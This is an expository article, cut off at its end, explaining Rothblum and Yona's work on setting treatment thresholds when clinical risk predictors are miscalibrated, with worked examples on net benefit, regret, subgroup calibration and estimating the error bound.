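# Rothblum and Yona on Decision-Making Under Miscalibration

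## Acting on predicted risks before 2022

A risk predictor is a model that gives each person a probability of some event, such as a heart attack within ten years. The people who use these probabilities usually face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to prescribe a drug. They commonly treat everyone whose probability is above a cut-off. Choosing the cut-off is a solved problem if the probabilities are right. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) asked where to set it when the probabilities are wrong by a limited amount.

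Rothblum and Yona open with the example of a treatment that is worthwhile for anyone whose true risk exceeds 5%, and a patient whose predicted risk is 4%. If the model is right, the patient is better off without treatment. If the model underestimates the risk, the true risk may be 6%, and the doctor will regret not treating the patient. With a cut-off of 3%, the doctor would treat this patient, but will regret it if the model overestimates the risk.

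Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona were computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel when they wrote the paper. Rothblum is one of the four inventors of multicalibration, a standard that requires risk estimates to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall.

### The therapeutic threshold

The 5% in the example comes from what is at stake in the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer published the reasoning in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. A decision to treat or not can end in four ways, each with its own utility: a true positive (treating someone who has the disease, U_TP), a false positive (treating someone who does not, U_FP), a false negative (leaving a sick person untreated, U_FN) and a true negative (leaving a healthy person alone, U_TN). For a patient whose true risk is r, the expected utilities are

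treat: r · U_TP + (1 − r) · U_FP

do not treat: r · U_FN + (1 − r) · U_TN

Write B = U_TP − U_FN for the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and H = U_TN − U_FP for the harm of treating someone who does not. The two lines are equal when r · B = (1 − r) · H. The risk at which that happens is the therapeutic threshold, t*, and it satisfies

(1 − t*) / t* = B / H.

With t* = 0.05, the left side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a 5% threshold means the benefit of one justified treatment outweighs the harm of up to nineteen needless ones. The same formula can be used to calculate a threshold from utilities. For colorectal cancer, Rothblum and Yona quote utilities of −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for a cancer found early, −1 for a needless procedure and 0 for a healthy person left alone. These give B = 89 and H = 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

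Only the ratio matters, which helps because doctors can often state a ratio when they could not put a number on each outcome. But t* is a level of true risk, and the doctor sees only a prediction. Using the prediction in place of the true risk is safe if the predictor is calibrated.

### Calibration and how to measure its failure

A predictor is calibrated if, among people given the prediction v, a fraction v experience the predicted event. For example, four of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 4% should fall ill. Calibration is a weak requirement, because a model that assigns everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between patients.

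Real models' predictions have some error, usually summarized in one of two ways. For example, a hypothetical model might give each of 1,000 people one of three predictions.

| Predicted risk | People | Events | True event rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 600 | 36 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in the last column, here 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many people receive each prediction. Here it is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.022. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so a guarantee on the MCE is stronger than the same guarantee on the ECE. Rothblum and Yona work with both, and write α for the miscalibration bound, the largest error the decision-maker expects.

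Neither figure shows which decisions go wrong. With a treatment threshold of 5%, the small gap in the top row leads to the wrong decision for 600 people, while the big gap in the bottom row changes no decisions, since 40% and 50% are both above the threshold.

### Net benefit and clinical harm

To put a price on such mistakes, medical statisticians mostly use net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), looking for a measure that would take clinical consequences into account and yet need no data beyond the set on which researchers test the model. For N patients,

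net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t*/(1 − t*),

where TP and FP count the true and false positives. The weight on false positives is just H/B, so the result is in units of true positives.

In the table, a doctor with a 5% threshold treats the 400 people in the lower two rows. Of these, 100 have the event and 300 do not, which gives 0.100 − 0.300/19 = 0.084. If the doctor ignored the model and treated all 1,000, the result would be 0.136 − 0.864/19 = 0.090. Using the model is therefore worse than not having one, by the equivalent of about six true positives per 1,000 patients.

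That shortfall, called clinical harm, is the amount by which using the model does worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. A decision curve plots the scores of all three options over a range of thresholds. Treating no one always scores zero. Treating everyone scores above zero when t* is below the overall event rate (13.6% in the table) and below zero when t* is above it. A useful model scores higher than both across the thresholds that doctors and patients actually hold.

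In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proved in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that a calibrated model cannot be clinically harmful. Treating a person from a group whose true event rate is r adds (r − t*)/(1 − t*) to the total net benefit. This amount is positive when r is above t* and negative when it is below. Under calibration the prediction equals r, so a cut-off at t* selects exactly the groups in which treatment increases net benefit, and neither treating everyone nor treating no one can do better.

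The proof requires calibration at every predicted value, which Van Calster and colleagues call "moderate" calibration. A model may still do harm even if its average prediction matches the overall event rate and it passes the usual two-number check for general over- or underestimation and for predictions that are too extreme. They rank strong calibration above moderate, and it requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. They think strong calibration is utopian and that pursuing it leads researchers to build overcomplicated models.

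### Evidence that miscalibrated models do harm

The best-known case is the Framingham equation, an American formula for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, had adapted it for British use. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested that version on the records of two million patients from 364 general practices, who had 93,564 cardiovascular events. It overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at every age from 35 to 74. Its errors for women were less consistent, apparently because it handled age badly.

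Doctors at the time classed patients as high-risk if their predicted risk was 20% or more. At that threshold, QRISK2, a rival British score, found five more cases per 1,000 men than Framingham did, without increasing unnecessary treatment. For women, Framingham was no better than using no model. Collins and Altman concluded that Framingham had no clinical benefit for either sex at the 20% threshold, but they did not call it harmful. Van Calster and Vickers later described the same results as harm at thresholds of around 20% and higher. The two accounts are consistent if Framingham's decision curve meets the treat-no-one line near 20% and stays below it at higher thresholds.

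A man with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 15%, so treating him at a threshold of 20% adds (0.15 − 0.20)/0.80, a loss of roughly 0.06. Men with much higher predictions still gain from treatment, and the model turns harmful once the losses near the threshold outweigh those gains. About 78% of patients had no recorded cholesterol ratio, a weakness in the data, so Collins and Altman had to fill in the values statistically. The 20% threshold is also out of date. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, which presents a newer score, reports that UK guidelines put high risk at 10%.

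In *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), Van Calster and Vickers used simulations to test how generally miscalibration affects decisions. They generated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and predictive strength, calculated each patient's true risk, and then distorted the risks in four ways: too high, too low, too extreme, or too close to the average. Miscalibration lowered net benefit in every case. It caused outright harm when a model underestimated risk at a threshold below the event rate or overestimated risk at a threshold above it.

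The pattern makes sense given the default strategies. When t* is below the event rate, the better default is to treat everyone, and a model that underestimates risk withholds treatment from people who would benefit. When t* is above the event rate, the better default is to treat no one, and overestimation causes the harm. Predictions too close to the average wasted information but never did harm. The harm was also smaller for models that separated patients well and for thresholds near the event rate.

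Van Calster and Vickers found the same thing in real patients. They built a model to predict whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, using data from 150 men treated in Norway, and tested it on 315 men in Indiana. Its predictions were far too extreme. The model did worse than classing every patient as benign at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classing none as benign between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating it removed the harm, but the correction used the outcomes of the same Indiana patients on whom they then judged the model, and a hospital has no such outcomes when deciding about its next patient.

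### Calibration within subgroups

A perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong about groups of people, because calibration concerns averages over everyone who shares a prediction. Suppose a model gives 2,000 people a risk of 4%, and 80 of them have the event, so both the ECE and the MCE are zero. Suppose also that the 2,000 people form two equal groups, with 70 events in the first and 10 in the second. The true rates are then 7% and 1%. A doctor with a 5% threshold treats nobody, which is right for the second group but in the first forgoes 0.070 − 0.930/19 = 0.021, or 21 true positives per 1,000 people. The model therefore does considerable clinical harm in the first group, although it does none in the population as a whole.

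Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration as the remedy. They start from a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, after excluding at most a fraction α of its members, the average true risk of those who receive prediction v is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection. The groups need not be legally protected. The collection might contain every group defined by some combination of four recorded attributes, in which case the split in the example could not stay hidden if four attributes were enough to describe it.

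To reach this standard, their method searches for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts those predictions toward that average, and repeats until it finds no more violations. This barely reduces accuracy, and any large change it makes to an existing model is an improvement. The method requires data from patients with known outcomes, and their bound on how many grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also with 1/α to the power 5.5, where α is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by about 45.

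### The advice in 2022

Almost everyone who had studied the harm concluded that models should be better calibrated. Collins and Altman wanted the Framingham equation recalibrated to the British population before doctors continued using it. Van Calster and colleagues recommended simpler models, predictions shrunk toward the average, and at least 200 events and 200 non-events in any data set used to check a calibration curve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) added in *Calibration* that models need updating after they go into use.

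This is good advice, but it leaves some error. Samples are finite, and patients in one hospital or decade differ from those in another. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) cites systematic deviations from calibration in newer models too, from neural networks to large language models. Multicalibration itself has a tolerance α greater than zero.

The standard tools made it hard to ask what a doctor should do about the remaining error. In the definition of net benefit, t* sets both the weight on false positives and the cut-off for treatment. An analyst using that definition can compare two models at the same threshold, but cannot ask whether a different cut-off would serve the same patients better. The earlier literature offered a recommendation about the model but did not say whether to treat the patient at 4%. Rothblum and Yona kept the weight on false positives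 set by t* and let the cut-off vary, and they describe the result as the start of the study of decisions under miscalibration.

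## The 2022 result: the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret

Ordinary decision curve analysis cannot test a cut-off other than t*, because changing the cut-off also changes the relative weight given to the two kinds of error. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues give an example in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This cut-off implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

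Suppose the model underestimates risk, and someone proposes doing the biopsy at a predicted risk of 15%. At that threshold, the usual formula counts a missed cancer as almost six times as bad as a needless biopsy (0.85/0.15). The man's preferences have not changed, but the new score weighs the two errors differently, so it isn't comparable with the score at 20%.

Rothblum and Yona therefore use t* only for the costs, and the doctor treats everyone whose prediction is above a separate cut-off, t. They also change the units. The original formula fixes the value of a true positive at 1, which makes the scale lopsided, because scores cannot exceed the event rate but have no lower limit. Rothblum and Yona instead set the smaller of B and H to 1 and keep their ratio. At t* = 0.05, a needless treatment then costs 1 and a justified one is worth 19. Treating a group that makes up a share μ of the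 population and has a true event rate r adds

μ · (r − t*) / min(t*, 1 − t*)

to the net benefit, and the net benefit of a cut-off t is the sum over all groups with predictions above t.

### Regret and its worst case

The regret of a cut-off is the net benefit of the best cut-off for the same predictor and population, minus its own:

regret(t) = max over all t′ of [net benefit(t′)] − net benefit(t)

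The doctor could identify the best cut-off only after seeing the outcomes. The hypothetical model predicted a 4% risk for 600 of 1,000 people, but their true event rate was 6%. With t* = 0.05 and a cut-off of 0.05, the doctor does not treat these 600, and any cut-off below 0.04 would have been better. The regret is 0.6 × (0.06 − 0.05)/0.05 = 0.12. Dividing this by 19 converts it into true positives and gives the same shortfall as before, about six per 1,000 people.

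Regret equals clinical harm in this case because the best cut-off treats everyone. In general, regret is at least as large as clinical harm, because it compares t with every cut-off from 0 to 1, including 0, which treats everyone, and 1, which treats no one. An upper limit on regret is therefore also an upper limit on clinical harm.

Regret cannot be negative, because t is itself one of the cut-offs in the comparison. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, write that Rothblum and Yona's concept permits negative values, but this is true only of a comparison between two given cut-offs. Because regret is measured only against the best cut-off, it leaves out the harm done when a model ranks patients in the wrong order, which no cut-off can repair. Dominitz and Manski instead measure regret against a decision-maker who knows the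 true risks, as does *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025).

A doctor who knows only that the calibration error is at most α cannot calculate the regret of any cut-off. But for each cut-off there is a worst case, the largest regret that any predictor and population within the bound could produce. The conservative threshold is the cut-off whose worst case is least bad:

conservative threshold = the t that minimizes [max of regret(t) over all predictors and populations with error at most α]

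Rothblum and Yona call this solution distribution-free because it depends only on α and t*, not on the predictor or on how risks are spread among the patients. Two hospitals with the same treatment and the same bound therefore use the same cut-off, however different their patients are. The doctor needs no outcome data beyond what supports the choice of α. The disadvantage is that the doctor is guarding against populations that may be very different from the real one.

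### The therapeutic threshold with and without calibration

Under perfect calibration, t* has no regret. Rothblum and Yona prove this by extending Van Calster and colleagues' argument about clinical harm from the two default strategies to every threshold. Lowering the threshold below t* would add groups that reduce the net benefit, and raising it above t* would drop groups that increase the net benefit.

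A small calibration error can cause large regret if t* is extreme. In Rothblum and Yona's example, every patient has a predicted risk of 1 and a true risk of 1 − α, and t* = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of steps in their probability scale. With m = 100 and α = 0.05, the predicted risk is 100%, the true risk is 95%, and treatment is worthwhile only above 99%. The treatment must be dangerous, since one needless use cancels out the benefit of 99 justified ones. A doctor who applies t* to the predictions treats everyone, for a net benefit of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, so the regret is 4.

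In general, the regret in this example is αm − 1. (The paper gives it as 1 − αm, which is the net benefit.) With a scale of 1,000 steps and a threshold of 99.9%, the same five-point error gives a regret of 49.

This does not yet show that t* is the wrong cut-off, because every cut-off has a worst case, and the one for t* might still have been the mildest.

### The formula

Rothblum and Yona's main theorem gives the conservative threshold for both measures of miscalibration. As fractions, for α below one half, the formulas are:

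| Therapeutic threshold | If the MCE is at most α | If the ECE is at most α |
|---|---|---|
| t* below α | 2t* − α, but at least 0 | 1 + α − α/t*, but at least 0 |
| t* from α to 1 − α | t* | t* |
| t* above 1 − α | 2t* − (1 − α), but at most 1 | αt*/(1 − t*), but at most 1 |

Nothing changes unless t* lies within α of 0 or 1. A doctor with a 20% threshold and a model that may be off by ten percentage points should still treat at 20%. Near the ends of the scale, the cut-off moves outward, and under the MCE it reaches 0 when t* is half of α. These are some values for α = 0.1:

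| t* | Conservative threshold (MCE) | Conservative threshold (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.047 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.92 | 0.94 | 1 |

For the ECE, the printed theorem sets the minimum threshold at one step above 0 on the scale, while the proof uses 0. Zero is the better choice because the higher threshold leaves patients with the lowest possible prediction untreated. Under an ECE bound of 0.1, about a tenth of the population could have that prediction and all fall ill.

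Whether the doctor treats the patient with a predicted risk of 4%, given a treatment threshold of 5%, depends on α. Under the MCE, the cut-off is 0.10 − α once α exceeds 0.05, so the doctor treats this patient if α is above 0.06. Under the ECE, the cut-off is 1 − 19α, so the doctor treats this patient if α is above about 0.0505. The ECE cut-off falls abruptly. It is still 5% at α = 0.05, but by α = 0.053 the doctor treats everyone.

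At the same α, the ECE formula moves the cut-off further because a bound on the average error is a weaker guarantee. But the same model usually has a smaller ECE than MCE. The hypothetical model with three predictions had an MCE of 0.10 and an ECE of 0.022. With t* = 0.05, a doctor who puts 0.10 into the MCE formula gets a cut-off of 0 and treats everyone, which is the best policy for that population. A doctor who puts 0.022 into the ECE formula keeps the cut-off at 5% and incurs the full regret of 0.12. The choice of measure can matter as much as the size of the error. Rothblum and Yona preferred the ECE in their tests on patient data.

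Many real thresholds are low enough that the rule can recommend intervention for everyone. The colorectal cancer utilities gave a threshold of about 1.1%, so an MCE bound of 2.3 percentage points is enough to send everyone for the procedure. Dominitz and Manski cite an American guideline that recommends some form of preventive treatment for women whose predicted five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%, but they found no stated rationale for the figure. If it is the true therapeutic threshold, a doctor who allows for an MCE of 3.4 points would have to offer preventive treatment to every woman, whatever risk the model predicted.

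### How the proof works

The worst case covers every possible predictor and population, too many to check one by one. Rothblum and Yona show that simple predictors produce the largest regret, derive a formula for that regret, and find the threshold that minimizes it.

When the bound is on the MCE, choosing t over a lower cut-off t′ changes the decision only for patients whose predictions lie between the two, whom the doctor treats at t′ but not at t. If these patients are grouped by prediction, the regret is the sum of each group's average benefit from treatment, weighted by the group's share of the population. The shares total at most 1, so the regret cannot exceed the average benefit in the group with the most to gain. It reaches this maximum when everyone belongs to that group, which the bound allows because the MCE limits the error in each group separately. The same reasoning applies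 to higher cut-offs, so the worst predictor gives everyone the same prediction.

There are then two ways for a cut-off to fail. If everyone has a prediction of exactly t, the doctor treats no one, and the true risk may be as high as t + α. If everyone has a prediction just above t, the doctor treats everyone, and the true risk may be as low as t − α. Since risks must stay between 0 and 1, the worst-case regret is

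max{ min(1, t + α) − t*, t* − max(0, t − α) } / min(t*, 1 − t*)

Raising t increases the loss from missed treatment and reduces the loss from needless treatment. Where the limits of 0 and 1 play no part, these losses are α + (t − t*) and α − (t − t*). They are equal at t = t*, so the cut-off remains at t* in the middle of the scale. When t is below α, however, t − α is negative and the true risk cannot be that low, so the loss from needless treatment cannot exceed t*. Lowering the cut-off then reduces the loss from missed treatment without increasing the worst-case loss from needless treatment, and both losses equal t* when t = 2t* − α.

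With α = 0.1 and t* = 0.08, the figures are:

| Cut-off | Regret if all go untreated | Regret if all get treatment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.08 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving from the therapeutic threshold to the conservative one lowers the worst-case regret from 1.25 to 1. Measured in true positives, the regret falls from about 11 per 100 people to about 9.

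This proof does not carry over directly to the ECE, because moving everyone into the group with the largest error would raise the average error. Rothblum and Yona instead merge all the patients whose predictions lie between t and t′ into one group, with their average prediction and average true risk. They put everyone else in a second group with a predicted and true risk of 0. Merging cannot raise the ECE, because overestimates and underestimates within the merged group partly cancel. It also leaves the regret unchanged, so two predicted values are enough.

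The second group makes the worst case harder to guard against, because the whole error can fall on a few people. With α = 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.08, about 11% of the population could have a prediction of 0.08 and a true risk of 100%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.06 reduces the worst-case regret only from 1.25 to 1.22, because almost as many people could have a prediction of 0.06 and be certain to fall ill. This is why the ECE formula gives a cut-off of 0 in a case where the MCE formula gives 0.06.

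### Ties, and what the guarantee is worth

Every cut-off from 0 to 0.06, including the 0.03 and 0.06 in the table, has a worst-case regret of exactly 1. The regret reaches 1 when everyone's prediction is just above the cut-off and nobody falls ill, because the doctor then treats everyone unnecessarily. Treating everyone without looking at the model has the same worst-case regret.

This is true whenever t* is below α, for both measures of error. Using t* as the cut-off gives the doctor a worst-case regret of α/t*, which is 10 when t* is 1% and α is ten percentage points. The conservative threshold limits the regret to 1, but so does treating everyone. When t* is near 1, treating no one does equally well. The theorem is therefore a good reason to abandon t* as the cut-off when it is within α of 0 or 1, but it is not a reason to keep using the model.

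When t* is low, the MCE formula gives the highest of the tied cut-offs, and there is a separate argument for this choice. Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions*, considered a single patient whose risk lies between two known limits. If the doctor treats, the largest possible regret is proportional to the distance between t* and the lower limit. If the doctor does not treat, it is proportional to the distance between t* and the upper limit. The choice with the smaller maximum regret is the one that would be right if the patient's risk were at the midpoint of the two limits.

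For a prediction v and an MCE bound α, the limits are v − α and v + α, cut off at 0 and 1. When v is below α, the range runs from 0 to v + α, and its midpoint, (v + α)/2, is above t* exactly when v is above 2t* − α. This is Rothblum and Yona's formula. The midpoint rule also matches the formula in the middle and at the top of the scale. The rule leaves no ties because it minimizes regret for each prediction separately, while the worst case for the whole population depends on only one group.

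The midpoint also shows more clearly why the cut-off moves. Risk cannot be below zero, so when α is larger than the predicted risk, the error can be larger upward than downward, and the midpoint rises above the prediction. For the patient with a predicted risk of 4%, α = 0.03 puts the true risk between 1% and 7%. The midpoint is 4%, below the 5% threshold, and the doctor should not treat. With α = 0.08, the range is 0% to 12%, the midpoint is 6%, and the doctor should treat. Rothblum and Yona instead justify treatment by saying that the potential benefit if the model has underestimated the risk is much larger than the potential harm if it has overestimated it, but the 5% threshold already accounts for that nineteen-to-one ratio.

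Rothblum and Yona describe their approach as "conservatism in the face of uncertainty". Here, being conservative can mean treating more people, although a conservative doctor is usually one who holds back. When t* is close to 0, missing a sick patient is by far the worse mistake, so the conservative threshold is lower than t*. When t* is close to 1, needless treatment is the worse mistake, so the conservative threshold is higher than t*.

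Minimizing worst-case regret is also different from maximizing worst-case utility, the criterion that *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* applies to weaker forms of calibration. Manski showed that, if illness is worse than health with or without treatment, a doctor who maximizes worst-case expected utility acts as if the patient's risk were at its upper limit. With α = 0.1, that doctor would lower a 20% cut-off to 10%, whereas Rothblum and Yona would keep it at 20%. At t* = 0.92, maximizing worst-case utility lowers the cut-off to 0.82, while minimizing worst-case regret raises it to 0.94.

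## Tests on patient data and the 2023 subgroup version

The conservative threshold is designed for the worst case, and most real populations are milder, so the rule could do patients more harm than good. Rothblum and Yona tested it on the records of 2,159 patients from two trials of tirilazad, an experimental drug for traumatic brain injury. The outcome to predict was death within six months, which happened to 23% of the patients.

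### The brain-injury trials

Rothblum and Yona fitted a logistic regression to a random 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 20%, about 430 people, of whom about 100 died. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of about 0.8, meaning that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived about 80% of the time. The test involved no actual treatment. They varied t* and calculated the net benefit at each value. The model did better than both default strategies at thresholds between 10% and 40% and did no harm at any threshold.

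To compare the ECE and MCE versions of the rule, they repeated the random split 100 times. Each time they measured both errors on the test patients, put each into its formula, and compared the resulting net benefit with that of using t* as the cut-off. The ECE version gave a small gain, the most one could expect with a well-calibrated model. The MCE version often gave a loss. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the event rates among them were erratic and the largest gap between predicted and observed risk was wide, even though the model worked well at lower risks. With an MCE of 0.3, for example, a doctor with a 15% threshold would treat everyone, even though the model was useful at that threshold.

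The MCE version fails here because it doesn't account for how many people receive each prediction. Rothblum and Yona suggest that later work could explore using records without outcomes to count these people. The comparison also favors both versions of the rule, since no doctor knows the error on future patients in advance.

In the next experiment, Rothblum and Yona fixed α beforehand at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 and trained the model on between 20% and 80% of the data, with ten random splits for each size. With little training data, the conservative threshold did better than t*. With more data, the model was better calibrated, and a large α greatly reduced net benefit. They conclude that α should match the error one actually expects.

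These results are equally weighted averages over all values of t* from 0 to 1, so they are hard to apply to any one treatment. With α = 0.05, the rule leaves nine-tenths of the thresholds unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the remaining tenth. Rothblum and Yona's scale gives errors at those thresholds a lot of weight. Failing to treat a patient whose true risk is five percentage points above t* counts as a loss of 0.1 when t* is 50% and 5 when t* is 1%.

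The last experiment concerned hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen before or at admission. Rothblum and Yona trained one model without this variable and tested it separately on patients with and without hypoxia. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds those patients would have been better off if the doctor had used no model. The ECE version of the rule, with α = 0.2, nearly eliminated this harm.

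Part of that success follows automatically from the ECE formula. With α = 0.2, a doctor using the formula treats everyone when t* is below about 17% and no one when it is above about 83%. Neither policy can do clinical harm at these thresholds, provided that between 17% and 83% of the patients with hypoxia died. The formula changes nothing at thresholds from 20% to 80%, so the harm it removed must have been below 20% or above 80%, where a doctor could also have avoided it by ignoring the model. If the same α were applied to all the patients, the doctor would ignore the model at thresholds from 10% to 17%, where it was useful for the whole population.

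Rothblum and Yona introduce this as a test on subgroups absent from the training data, but they report training the model on the entire data set and leaving out only the variable that separates the groups. They could have run a harder test by training on one trial and testing on the other, since one was international and the other American. The evidence comes from a single data set, and they either took α from the test patients or picked it by hand. The test sets in the 80/20 splits also had only about half the 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for checking a calibration curve.

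### The rule applied to subgroups

The version that Rothblum and Yona published in January 2023 at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science, is mainly about subgroups. In the 2022 preprint, they considered calibration across the whole population and discussed fairness in only one paragraph of the introduction. In the published abstract, they ask how decisions affect protected demographic groups when the decision-maker knows only a bound on the miscalibration within those groups. Their answer is still the conservative threshold. The abstract no longer mentions tests on real data.

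The proof carries over to subgroups without any change. It covers every possible population, and a subgroup is a population.

Rothblum and Yona see a two-way link between their work and multicalibration. Van Calster and colleagues' proof that a calibrated model does no clinical harm also applies within a group, so multicalibration protects each group from such harm. If the tolerance is above zero, some harm is still possible, but it is limited. With t* = 5% and an MCE of one percentage point within the group, a doctor who uses t* as the cut-off loses at most about 10 true positives per 1,000 members. In the earlier example of two hidden groups with true rates of 7% and 1%, the group with the 7% rate lost 21 per 1,000.

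A doctor with multicalibrated predictions still has to decide whom to treat, and the conservative threshold limits the worst-case regret of every group. However, the predictor's tolerance α can be smaller than the calibration error needed in the threshold formulas, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group. In the worst case, the exempt members have an error of 1 and the others an error of α, so the group's ECE can be almost 2α and its MCE has no useful limit. The difference can change the decision. With a tolerance of 0.03 and t* = 5%, using 0.03 in the ECE formula leaves the cut-off at 5%, but the safe value is about 0.06, and with that value the doctor treats everyone.

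Since the formulas use only α and t*, a predictor that is multicalibrated with a single tolerance needs only one cut-off for all groups. The doctor then doesn't have to choose which group's cut-off to use for a patient who is, for example, a woman, an immigrant and over 65.

If the bounds differ between groups, the cut-offs may differ too. Suppose that t* is 5% and the MCE is at most two percentage points in a large group and eight in a small one. The cut-off stays at 5% in the large group but falls to 2% in the small one, so of two patients with a predicted risk of 3%, only the one in the small group gets treatment. This is defensible because that patient's true risk could be from 0% to 11%, with a midpoint of 5.5%, while the other patient's is between 1% and 5%.

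A common cut-off does not solve the problem, because it raises the worst-case regret in one of the groups. At 5%, the small group's worst-case regret is 1.6 instead of 1. At 2%, the large group's is 1 instead of 0.4.

Different cut-offs are harder to defend when t* is high. With t* = 95% and the same two bounds, the cut-off is 95% for the large group and 98% for the small one. Suppose a lender makes a loan only if the chance of repayment is at least 95%. Applicants from the small group would need a higher score than everyone else simply because the lender's model is less reliable for them. If it is less reliable because lenders turned such applicants away in the past, the rule prolongs their exclusion. Rothblum and Yona minimize each group's own worst case, and they say in the preprint that equalizing treatment rates or error rates between groups is not their objective.

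### How far subgroup errors can be reduced

Unequal cut-offs matter less if the error is small in every group. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) applied an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm to two medical scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for bone fractures. They had data on more than a million patients for each score and formed subgroups from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

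Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. Barda and colleagues compared each group's average prediction with its event rate. The algorithm reduced the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for FRAX, so the standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%.

The conditions were favorable. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review, each subgroup had at least 5,000 people, and the test patients, although new to the algorithm, came from the same health organization as the other patients. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) wrote that the case for using a related method in changed populations had so far been theoretical, and set out to test it. The measure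 is also coarse. A group's average prediction can be right even if its low predictions are too low and its high ones too high, so a good average does not limit how large the ECE or the MCE can be.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues, in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, published a much broader comparison in 2024. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine data sets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, and compared the results with ordinary training and with standard recalibration. One data set was MEPS, an American survey of medical spending with about 10,000 records. These are some of the ECEs they measured on it:

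| Model | All people | Worst group | Worst group after multicalibration | Worst group after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Small neural network | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.108 |
| Support vector machine | 0.143 | 0.376 | 0.122 | 0.231 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.277 | 0.544 | 0.122 | 0.128 |

The multicalibration column is for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. Isotonic regression is a standard method that adjusts predictions to fit the observed event rates without reversing the order of the predictions, and it does not take groups into account. Multicalibration greatly improved the two badly calibrated models but not the two well-calibrated ones, and it lowered the accuracy of the logistic regression from 86.6% to 83.5%. A newer algorithm did not significantly improve the well-calibrated models either.

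Results were better on text and images, where Hansen and colleagues had more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases, in one from 0.07 to 0.02, and isotonic regression reduced it in four. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way existing algorithms round the predictions to a limited set of values at every step.

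The first two columns of the table matter most to a doctor choosing α. The logistic regression's error in its worst group was almost five times its overall error. With t* = 5%, setting α to 0.022 leaves the cut-off unchanged, but setting it to 0.106 means treating everyone in that group. An α estimated from the whole population can therefore be far too small for the people who most need the protection.

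Small groups may also get no guarantee. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* set a tolerance of 0.01 but skipped groups with less than 0.1% of the sample, to avoid fitting the model to noise. It also checked the average error over ranges of predictions, such as 0% to 10%. A doctor with a 5% threshold would treat only some of the patients in that range, and the average over all of them does not show whether the predictions near 5% are right.

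### Estimating the bound

The main practical objection to Rothblum and Yona's rule is that the doctor has to know α. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why calibration error is hard to measure. A model with finely graded probabilities may give each patient a different one, so the observed event rate at each predicted value is either 0 or 1. In one of the paper's examples, a perfectly calibrated model makes predictions spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. Its true ECE is zero, but the ECE calculated directly from a sample is about 0.48, however large the sample.

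The usual solution is to group similar predictions. Suppose a hospital has outcomes for T patients and rounds their predictions to a scale of m steps. The rounding adds an error of about 1/m. Each step has about T/m patients, so chance adds an error of about √(m/T) to its event rate. A finer scale reduces the rounding error but increases the effect of chance. The two balance when m is about T^(1/3), and the error in the estimated ECE is then of order T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, this gives:

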